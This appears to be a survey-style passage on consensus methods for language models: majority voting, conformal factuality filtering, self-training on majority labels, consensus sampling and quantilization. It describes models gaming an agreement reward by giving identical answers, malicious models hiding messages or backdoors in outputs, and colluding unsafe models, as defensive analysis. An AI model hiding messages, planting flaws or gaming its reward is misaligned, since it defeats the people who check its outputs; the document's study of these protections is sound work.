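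ConGrs built on methods from 2024. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) treated each sentence as a claim, grouped similar sentences from 50 samples and discarded the small groups. A model then merged the longest sentence from each remaining group into one answer. For questions with list answers, the method voted on each item.

The table shows results for ChatGPT on QAMPARI, a set of such list questions. Recall is the share of correct items that the answer includes.

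| Method | Items listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| Single answer with poorly supported items removed | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Merged answer, items checked against Wikipedia instead | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Removing items from one answer raised precision but lowered recall. Atomic Self-Consistency improved both because it could add correct items from other samples. The 50 samples together contained 40.1% of the correct items, but the vote discarded almost half of those.

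In Ghosh and colleagues' later comparison, Atomic Self-Consistency kept less information than ConGrs. When both methods required support from three of five samples, OLMo's biographies had 9.0 supported facts per biography with Atomic Self-Consistency and 18.7 with ConGrs. Precision was also lower with Atomic Self-Consistency, at 82.7% compared with 86.2%. This may be partly because Atomic Self-Consistency votes on whole sentences, and one unusual detail can keep a sentence from matching the others.

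Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, avoided splitting the answers at all. Their method makes one prompt from each sample $r_j$, which contains the question $x$, the sample and the question again. The model processes all the prompts side by side, and the program picks each new token $y_t$ by adding up the log-probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_j \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, [x; r_j; x])$$

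Every prompt then continues from the same token. A detail that appears in only one sample tends to get a high probability from that sample's prompt and lower ones from the rest, so the method usually leaves it out without needing a threshold.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on LongFact, which asks for long descriptions of a subject. Recall is the number of true facts in an answer divided by 128, capped at 100%. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

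| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90.0% | 70.7% |
| Fine-grained self-consistency (rewrites the common parts) | 92.5% | 47.3% |
| Self-endorsement (rewrites from selected facts) | 91.8% | 47.7% |
| Integrative Decoding | 92.2% | 77.7% |

All three consensus methods raised precision by about two points, but the two that rewrote the answer from extracted parts lost about a third of the true facts. Integrative Decoding added true facts, raising recall by 1.9 to 11.4 points and precision by 0.6 to 2.2 points across six models. The comparison is slightly uneven because Integrative Decoding used 16 samples, while fine-grained self-consistency used four, which it had to fit into one prompt. The models were also small and from 2023 and 2024.

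### Choosing the threshold from a target error rate

None of these methods estimates how often the final answer will be entirely correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which uses questions with checked answers to choose a threshold that meets a target rate.

In the main version of the method, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. Each claim's score is the number of five extra samples that contain it, and the method keeps only claims whose scores meet a threshold. For each checked question, it finds the lowest safe threshold, where every claim kept at that threshold or any higher one is true. For example, with nine checked questions and a target of 80%, the method uses the eighth-lowest of the nine safe thresholds. If a new question is of the same kind, its safe threshold is equally likely to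 have any rank among the ten. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case every claim kept is true.

With $n$ checked questions and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the method uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th lowest safe threshold. The 80% guarantee is an average over questions and may not hold for a particular person or subject.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on biographies of 50 people. The method removed about half of the claims and raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much information the method can remove.

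Dropping claims doesn't help when the answer contains only one. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* also describes a more general approach, which makes the answer less specific until it is likely enough to be true. For example, if a model gives the wrong town in Kentucky as Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, "in Kentucky" is still true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) developed this idea for short answers, trading detail for a better chance of being right.

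Later tests show that a strict target can remove most claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models answered from documents they had searched for, and a 95% target left only 4–31% of the claims and any content in only 10–51% of the answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let the model decide when to search again, and 11–43% of claims and 17–60% of answers survived the same target.

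On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers in Rehman and Yeh's study were fully supported. After filtering at the 95% target, 89% of the remaining answers were fully supported, but only 17% of questions still had an answer. The share of questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer therefore fell from 65% to about 15%. Both studies tested filtering with search-based systems, and Rehman and Yeh scored claims by their similarity to the documents instead of by agreement among samples. A score that better separated true claims from false ones would allow a lower threshold and keep more of the true claims.

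Deleting claims afterwards can also break an answer whose parts depend on each other. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples complete answers whose claims score well together. It reports that this gives more useful answers than filtering does at a similar level of factuality, especially when claims depend on each other.

### False claims that most samples share

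Counting how many samples support each claim cannot remove a false claim that every sample repeats, because no true claim has more support. *DECK* (2026) suggests that one biography could contain both a widely repeated misconception and scattered inventions about obscure dates. A vote would tend to remove the inventions and keep the misconception, just as it keeps a self-consistent error in a short answer.

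Ghosh and colleagues give an example from five biographies of the Russian footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko. Each gave a different wrong birth date, so a vote would easily remove them all. But four wrongly said he started his career in Spartak Moscow's youth system, while only three gave the correct year of his move to Tottenham Hotspur, 2008, so any threshold strict enough to remove the Spartak claim would also remove the correct transfer date.

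Conformal calibration can detect that such errors are common, but it has no good way to remove them. When a false claim has the highest possible score, the only safe threshold removes every claim. If this happens on more than the allowed share of checked questions, the method returns nothing for any question. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties using GPT-4's stated confidence, which helps only if GPT-4 states lower confidence in the shared error than in the true claims around it.

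## What happens when the majority answer is used for training?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally needs questions with known answers. Several methods avoid this requirement by treating the model's own majority answer as correct. If the majority is wrong, the model is trained towards a wrong answer, which can affect its later answers and not just one response, as in ordinary voting.

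### The training loop

1. Draw several samples for each question in a batch.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give each sample a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that samples with above-average rewards become more likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces new samples and new labels.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct answer 45% of the time. A large vote makes the wrong answer the label. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far such a label can move the model when a penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages large changes. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, a complete update would give

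$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The table assumes that each update multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Updates | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

If the correct answer had started at 55%, the same calculation would have made it almost certain.

A real training update moves the model only part of the way towards the majority answer, and small votes sometimes pick the less common answer. If the model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time, that answer wins only 57% of three-sample votes. Ding (2026) shows in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that, with three samples, the average push towards an answer with probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is between one half and one. The wrong answer therefore still tends to become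 more common, though the correct answer can overtake it by luck early on.

### Test-Time Reinforcement Learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this loop to the test questions, without using the correct answers. The method, test-time reinforcement learning, takes a majority vote over 64 samples per question and trains on 32 of those samples. The table shows the percent accuracy of a single sample before and after training.

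| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After training, a single sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate than a vote over 64 samples from the original model, which scored 66.4% on MATH-500. The training therefore did more than teach the model to repeat its old majority answers. On that benchmark, training on majority answers worked nearly as well as training on the true answers.

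Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected format. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the average response of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 as its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. Responses were capped at 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have been cut off before finishing. Qwen models can also improve when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness.

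### Why wrong labels do not always ruin the training

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of TTRL's success to what they call a "lucky hit". When the majority label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were.

When the label is wrong, the share of rewards that are right is $1 - c - w$, where $c$ is the share of samples that are correct and $w$ is the share that match the label. With 5% correct and 17% matching the label, 78% of rewards are right, compared with none in the 55–45 example. Scattered errors therefore produce more accurate rewards than concentrated ones. This may help explain the small gains on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options, although the models may also have less knowledge of its subjects.

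Even then, the update for that question raises the probability of a wrong answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation, based on how questions affect each other. Each update combines many questions, and a question's own samples account for less than 1% of the change in its output. Correct labels push the weights partly in a shared direction, while the errors from wrong labels push in largely unrelated directions. With four times as many questions, the shared push is four times as large, but the combined unrelated push only about doubles.

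In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

Wilson and colleagues also tested the effect of errors that share a pattern. They reversed about 20% of the rewards based on the true answers. Random reversals did not change the update's expected direction. When they instead chose the same share by response length, the update had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the correct direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They predict that training on majority answers will fail where many questions share an error, as with common misconceptions.

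In the 20-step training runs, majority labels improved accuracy less than true labels did. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with true labels. Its accuracy when voting over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Most of the single-sample gain from majority labels came from the model giving its most common answer more consistently.

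### Improvement followed by collapse

Longer training can destroy these gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the loop with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 maths problems. Accuracy on other tests at first rose about as fast as with true labels, peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns a full reward because all the samples match.

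He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with other models trained on DAPO.

| Model | When training failed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | By step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base model | By step 200 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | Around step 1,000 |

A model can still reason sensibly after its final answers stop making sense. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that, at step 846, worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, as it also did for a question about a spinning wheel. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that collapse under majority voting greatly reduced maths scores but barely affected coding and general knowledge, perhaps because it mostly damaged the boxed final answer.

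Training on more questions makes collapse more likely. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. In another test, they chose 32 questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC.

Ding explains the effect of the number of questions by comparing how quickly two changes happen during training. The model becomes more confident in its current answer to each question, but each question supplies only a small share of the updates. A change that pushes every answer the same way, such as a preference for 0, can build up across all the questions. With more questions, this shared change has more time to spread before the individual answers settle.

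In Ding's simplified model with two answers and three samples per question, collapse becomes likely above roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the initial probability of each question's leading answer and $\lambda$ measures how strongly a shared change affects every question. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the threshold is about 190 questions when the model starts at 55–45 and about 500 when it starts at 62–38. If the leading answer starts above 79%, no number of questions causes collapse.

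Ding also trained small neural networks to compare sums of digits. The networks never collapsed when they were built so that no change could push every answer the same way, but they did collapse when such a change was made possible again. However, one confident network that should have been stable according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

### Which questions improve and which get worse

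Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on many individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual maths problems as they trained three models with TTRL. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they had previously failed.

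The harm from training on majority answers depended on the model's starting ability. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which reliably answered 74.4% of the problems before training. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because gains on other problems outweighed the losses.

On the Llama problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of votes early in training but almost none in the final third. Problems whose accuracy fell rarely recovered. Wilson and colleagues had a more encouraging result on hard MATH-500 problems that were not used for training. After 20 steps, 13 of 66 wrong majorities had become correct, while only 4.4% of correct majorities had become wrong. The results may differ because TTRL returns to the same questions many times, which lets errors build up.

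Training on the majority answer is therefore most likely to help when that answer is already correct on most questions and the remaining errors are scattered. A model can improve even with many wrong labels if the errors are unrelated, as on AIME 2024. Training is riskiest when the model is undecided on many questions or strongly favours the same kind of error across them. Average accuracy alone does not show which of these cases applies.

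### Training on the most typical text

The same idea works for translations and summaries. Earlier methods used distillation, which trains the model to imitate texts chosen by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) so that it can produce similar texts without repeated sampling. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-GRPO, which instead uses each sample's average similarity to the others as its reward.

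The table compares these methods using COMET, which scores translation quality, and ROUGE-Lsum, which measures overlap with a human summary. The COMET scores are averages over three language pairs and two models.

| Method | Translation, COMET | Llama summaries, ROUGE-Lsum | Mistral summaries, ROUGE-Lsum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.616 | 0.362 | 0.231 |
| MBR selection | 0.711 | 0.365 | 0.247 |
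| Imitating MBR choices | 0.672 | 0.353 | 0.235 |
| C-GRPO | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.247 |

C-GRPO matched or beat MBR while producing only one text per request. For translation, MBR needed 32 texts and 1,024 comparisons per request. C-GRPO can exceed MBR because training changes which texts the model produces, while MBR can only choose among the original model's samples. But two very small Qwen2 models produced worse summaries after C-GRPO training.

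The variance of the output scores fell as quality improved. Quality therefore became more even, but this variance doesn't measure how similar the texts became or whether they lost detail. The evaluation also relied mainly on automatic scores, which MBR can raise without improving human ratings.

The car captions from earlier show the risk. "A red car", "a blue car" and "a car" had average similarities of 0.680, 0.645 and 0.775. If these are the rewards, their average is 0.692 when weighted by how often the model gives each caption. Only "a car" scores above that average, so training makes the vague caption more common. That raises its average similarity further, and the model may eventually stop naming the colour. Ordinary MBR doesn't change the model, so it can still produce "a red car" on another run.

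### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on that subset peaked. This kept performance on the other tests close to its best.

They also took all the labels from the original model, so the labels could not change during training. This prevented the collapse and did about as well as the usual loop at its best. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from a frozen model led to updates much less like those from true labels, even though they were nearly as accurate as fresh labels.

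Filtering by vote share can help too. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO questions with the largest majorities. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and ended close to the level reached by training on all of DAPO with true labels. *RESTRAIN* (2025) instead discourages every sampled answer to questions with weak majorities. Neither approach removes a wrong answer that wins by a large majority.

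In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the model to check its own solutions and discarded questions whose majority answer failed the check. With ordinary TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. With the checks, it stayed above 90%, and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Average accuracy on a first attempt was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL, and 4.7 to 5.9 points higher when the model could also correct its answer. The checker learned from majority labels, so it may still share some of the model's errors.

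Lin and colleagues' method tracked changes in the majority answer during training. It gave a small reward to strong minority answers while the majority was unstable, and skipped many updates once a contested answer had settled. For Llama-3.2-3B, the method reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four maths tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. For Qwen3-4B, where there was less damage to prevent, accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 59.7%.

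A few known answers can also stabilise training that uses a judge model's scores. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), training on these scores alone collapsed on school maths problems, and adding rewards based on known answers prevented this. Two small models scored 44.3% and 46.6% with the combined rewards, compared with 40.1% and 41.4% when they trained only on questions with known answers. Because the scores came from a judge rather than a vote, this is only indirect evidence about majority labels.

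Methods that use no outside information can reduce errors caused by voting on too few samples, but they have no general way to tell when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

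## When is the typical answer the safer one?

Choosing the typical output can discard dangerous answers as well as correct ones. If a model's harmful outputs are rare and don't resemble its ordinary ones, a rule that selects common outputs will almost always remove them.

Suppose an assistant that manages files can either ask before deleting a folder, which is safe, or delete it immediately, which is unsafe. The system draws 11 samples and takes the action that appears in most of them.

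| Chance that one sample is unsafe | Chance that the majority is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1% | less than one in a billion |
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |

The unsafe action wins the vote only if at least six of the 11 samples propose it. If each sample independently proposes it 1% of the time, the probability that it wins is about $462 \times 0.01^6$, since there are 462 ways to choose six samples from 11. If each sample proposes it 60% of the time, voting makes the unsafe action more likely than taking a single sample would.

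For voting to make the answer safer, the 1% unsafe rate has to apply to the request at hand. A model that averages 1% across requests might propose an unsafe action 60% of the time on one request in 60 and never on the others. Voting would then raise its average unsafe rate to about 1.3%.

### Consensus sampling

A model could hide a credit card number in an image, or plant a security flaw in a long program, in ways that no inspection of the output can detect. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposed a method for such cases that compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. A model that hides a message tends to give its own output a much higher probability than the other models do.

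The developer supplies $k$ models, assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a number of rounds, $R$. The program then follows these steps:

1. Pick a model at random and draw a candidate output $y$ from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
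4. If $y$ fails, start again with a new candidate. After $R$ failures, return nothing.

With three models and $s = 2$, the program accepts a candidate 90% of the time if the models give it probabilities of 4, 5 and 6 in a million. If one model gives it a probability of 10% and the other two each give it one in a million, the program accepts it about 0.003% of the time.

The limit on risk follows from the acceptance rule. The chance of drawing $y$ in a given round is the average of the probabilities that the $k$ models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance of returning $y$ in that round is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over any $s$ of the models, including the safest ones. Summing over all unsafe outputs and all $R$ rounds shows that the total risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the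 safest $s$ models.

In an invented example, two safe models each give a harmful output 1% of the time. Otherwise they give one of two good replies, A or B. The first model gives A 60% of the time and B 39%, while the second gives A 40% and B 59%. A third, malicious model always gives the harmful output. Picking one of the three models at random would return the harmful output 34% of the time.

| Rounds | Harmful output | Upper limit | No output |
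|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.6% |

Consensus sampling limits the harm that a few bad models can do, whereas a majority vote over actions suppresses one model's rare errors. If all three models were copies of one model, their probabilities would always match, so the program would accept the first candidate and the risk would be that of a single sample.

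Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a 20-digit number in its images. The method never returned an image with a hidden number, and with four rounds it always returned an image. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The test was easy because the malicious source gave its own image a probability of one and everything else zero.

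The method needs several safe models whose outputs overlap. In long texts, small differences in style compound with every token, so two safe models may give very different probabilities to the same text. The method would then almost always return nothing. Overlap is more realistic for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The method also offers little protection against a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that works on most of the models.

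### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all $R$ candidates fail, it keeps up to $s$ candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then adds up the $k - s$ highest model probabilities for each and returns the candidate with the largest total.

The paper tested both methods with simulated unsafe models and reports a "safe rate", the share of runs that returned a response from a safe model. An abstention therefore counts as a failure. The remaining runs must have returned a response from an unsafe model, which gives this breakdown:

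| Unsafe models | Method | Response from a safe model | Response from an unsafe model | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Original | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Minority | Reliable | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding | Original | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The reliable version gave far more responses from safe models, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. It is an improvement if abstaining is as bad as giving an unsafe response, but not if abstaining is harmless.

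The reliable version's limit on risk has an extra term, the chance that all $R$ candidates fail times the chance that the fallback response is unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible, but that holds only with many rounds or a large overlap. In the invented example, the reliable version would return the harmful output 30% of the time with two rounds, compared with 1.6% for the original. With five rounds, the rates would be 4.2% and 2.3%.

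### Quantilization

Unlike consensus sampling, quantilization tries to find the best output, but within limits. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it. It addresses the problem that the highest-scoring option may exploit a mistake in the score. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if its goal does not mention crashes.

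A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would normally take. It samples from the top fraction $q$ of these actions by score, in proportion to their original probabilities. An action with original probability $D(a)$ is then chosen with probability at most $D(a)/q$. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, choosing from the top 10% can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and from the top 1% by at most 100.

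Suppose a model gives an ordinary reply 90% of the time, an excellent one 9.9% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. An error in the scoring gives the harmful reply the highest score, and the excellent reply gets the second highest.

| Rule | Ordinary | Excellent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Most common reply | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
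| Highest score among 1,000 samples | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| Highest score of all | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Choosing the most common reply rules out both the harmful reply and the excellent one. The quantilizer almost always returns the excellent reply, but it makes the harmful one ten times as likely as it was originally. If the harmful reply were the most common, the first method would always return it, while a quantilizer could still avoid it if that reply had a low score.

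The bound's usefulness depends on the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask where such a distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also warn that lowering $q$ can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score may miss severe losses but not unlimited benefits. If the score may miss unlimited benefits but only limited losses, either imitating the trusted distribution or choosing the highest-scoring action gives a better guarantee. If the missed losses and benefits may both be unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee. The online essay *when to use quantilization* argues that fully general,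 autonomous tasks fall into this last category because actions can have far-reaching side effects.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. On all three, the quantilizers beat agents that maximised the flawed score. On a task with a hopping robot, choosing from the top 1% also clearly beat imitation. On the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee.

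### Pulling best-of-n towards typical responses

A common way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ samples and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return a response only if the model samples it, so it can make a harmful response at most $n$ times as likely. But if the reward model is flawed, performance can get worse as $n$ grows large, because the samples are more likely to include a response that the reward model overrates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that responses with low probability under the original model are more prone to this problem, called reward hacking.

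Minimum Bayes risk can act as a brake. In the same work that measured how far responses lay from the centre of the samples, Jinnai and colleagues added each response's average similarity to its reward $R(x,y)$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; R(x, y) + \beta \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'} u(y, y')$$

Suppose each response is scored by its reward plus $\beta$ times its average similarity to the other samples. Choosing the highest score is ordinary best-of-$n$ when $\beta = 0$ and approaches minimum Bayes risk as $\beta$ grows. If an unusual response has a reward of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.3, while a typical one has 0.6 and 0.8, the unusual response is selected until $\beta$ exceeds 0.6, when the typical one takes its place.

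The combined rule beat both best-of-$n$ and minimum Bayes risk in most tests with up to 128 samples. A more accurate reward model, rather than people, scored the outputs, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.32 to 0.40) with those of the reward models used for selection. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20, so a developer has to tune it for each reward model and task, although about ten examples were enough to find a good value.

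Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead measured typicality by how well a small network could predict a reward model's internal values. They trained the network on ordinary responses to GSM8K maths problems. They then subtracted its prediction error from the reward, which penalises unusual responses because the network's predictions are worse for them. The table shows a small Llama model's accuracy at the best number of samples, followed by its accuracy with 512 samples.

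| Test | Reward alone | Typicality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Combining the reward with a preference for typical responses worked best on GSM8K. On the other tests, ignoring the reward worked better, which suggests that the reward was a poor guide there. A strong preference for typical responses also has a drawback. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for rejecting better responses that were only slightly unusual.

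### What typicality discards

The typical answer can differ from the safe one when a patient has a rare disease. According to *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), there are more than 10,000 rare diseases, and patients wait four to eight years on average for an accurate diagnosis. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates that these diseases together affect about 5.9% of people.

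Suppose a patient's symptoms indicate a common illness with 95% probability and a rare disease with 5%, and a model's samples match these odds. A majority vote over many samples always selects the common illness, so it is right for 95% of such patients and misses every case of the rare disease. If missing the disease does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary test for it, the patient should have the test, because $0.05 \times 50$ is more than $0.95 \times 1$.

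A shortlist avoids the need to choose between the typical answer and a rarer one. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* describes a system in which a small specialised model supplies a larger model with candidate rare diseases. This keeps unlikely but serious possibilities that a vote could remove.

Voting can also make a minority viewpoint disappear. If a model gives one view on a disputed question 70% of the time and another 30%, single samples would show the second view to about 300,000 of a million users. If each user instead received the majority answer from many samples, almost nobody would see it. Minimum Bayes risk can cause a similar problem in original writing because it favours samples that resemble the others. An unusual opening to a story resembles few other samples, just as a caption naming the car's colour resembled fewer captions than "a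 car" did.

A discovery may be both rare and correct. If one sample contains a valid new proof but a wrong argument is more common, consensus will not select the proof.

### Can anyone trust a lone superior output?

Kalai and colleagues accept that their method discards outputs that only one model would give, even if those outputs seem better than the rest. They argue that this loss is unavoidable because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that a US standards agency approved and that later proved to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

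The argument is strong when the only evidence is the output and the probabilities the models give it. It is weaker when a verifier can provide other evidence. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid even if the model that wrote it is untrustworthy, so a system can accept a proof that only one model found. Kalai and colleagues suggest a related approach in which a small trusted model produces the output but only valid proofs count. The small model would rarely find a valid proof alone, so larger models could give it short hints.

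The verifier removes the objection only for the properties it checks. A valid proof could still carry a hidden message in its wording, and a program that passes every test could still contain a backdoor. Validity may be all that matters for a theorem, but passing the tests is not enough for software that controls a bank's payments.

### Severity, shared errors and abstention

Whether typicality is worth its cost depends partly on how bad the worst error is. Let $p$ be the chance that a single sample is unsafe, $v$ the chance that the selected output is unsafe, $L$ the harm from an unsafe output and $G$ the average benefit lost by discarding better but unusual outputs. Selecting the typical output is worthwhile if

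$$(p - v)L > G.$$

In the file example with a 1% unsafe rate, $v$ is almost zero, so voting is worthwhile if an unsafe deletion does more than 100 times as much harm as the average benefit lost. A ratio that high is plausible for deleting someone's only copy of their records, but not for a dull line in a story. At a rate of 60%, $p - v$ is −0.15, so voting makes an unsafe deletion more likely, and the harm this adds grows with the severity of the error.

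Some systems can also abstain. If a right answer is worth $B$, a wrong one is worth $-L$ and abstaining is worth zero, an answer with probability $c$ of being right is worth returning only if $cB > (1-c)L$. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports how often a panel of four models was right when it agreed unanimously. Using that rate as $c$ gives the upper limit on $L$ for returning a unanimous answer.

| Benchmark | Accuracy when unanimous | Highest acceptable cost of an error, relative to the value of a right answer |
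|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99.5% | 199 times |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 92.5% | 12 times |
| GPQA | 76.9% | 3.3 times |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2% | 2.4 times |

If all the models agreed on a maths answer, that would justify acting on it even if an error would have very serious consequences. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the models share too many errors for unanimity to justify that risk, and it is impossible to require more agreement than unanimity.

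Outside evidence can expose some shared errors. When *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) presented medical panels with counter-evidence, 14.0–26.5% of the wrong consensus answers changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful reason to abstain, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

Withholding an answer can also do harm. If that harm is $S$, returning the answer is worthwhile when $cB + S > (1-c)L$. A hospital system can pass an uncertain question about a drug dose to a pharmacist, so $S$ is small and a strict rule makes sense. For someone in an emergency with nobody else to ask, $S$ may be large enough that a doubtful answer is better than none.
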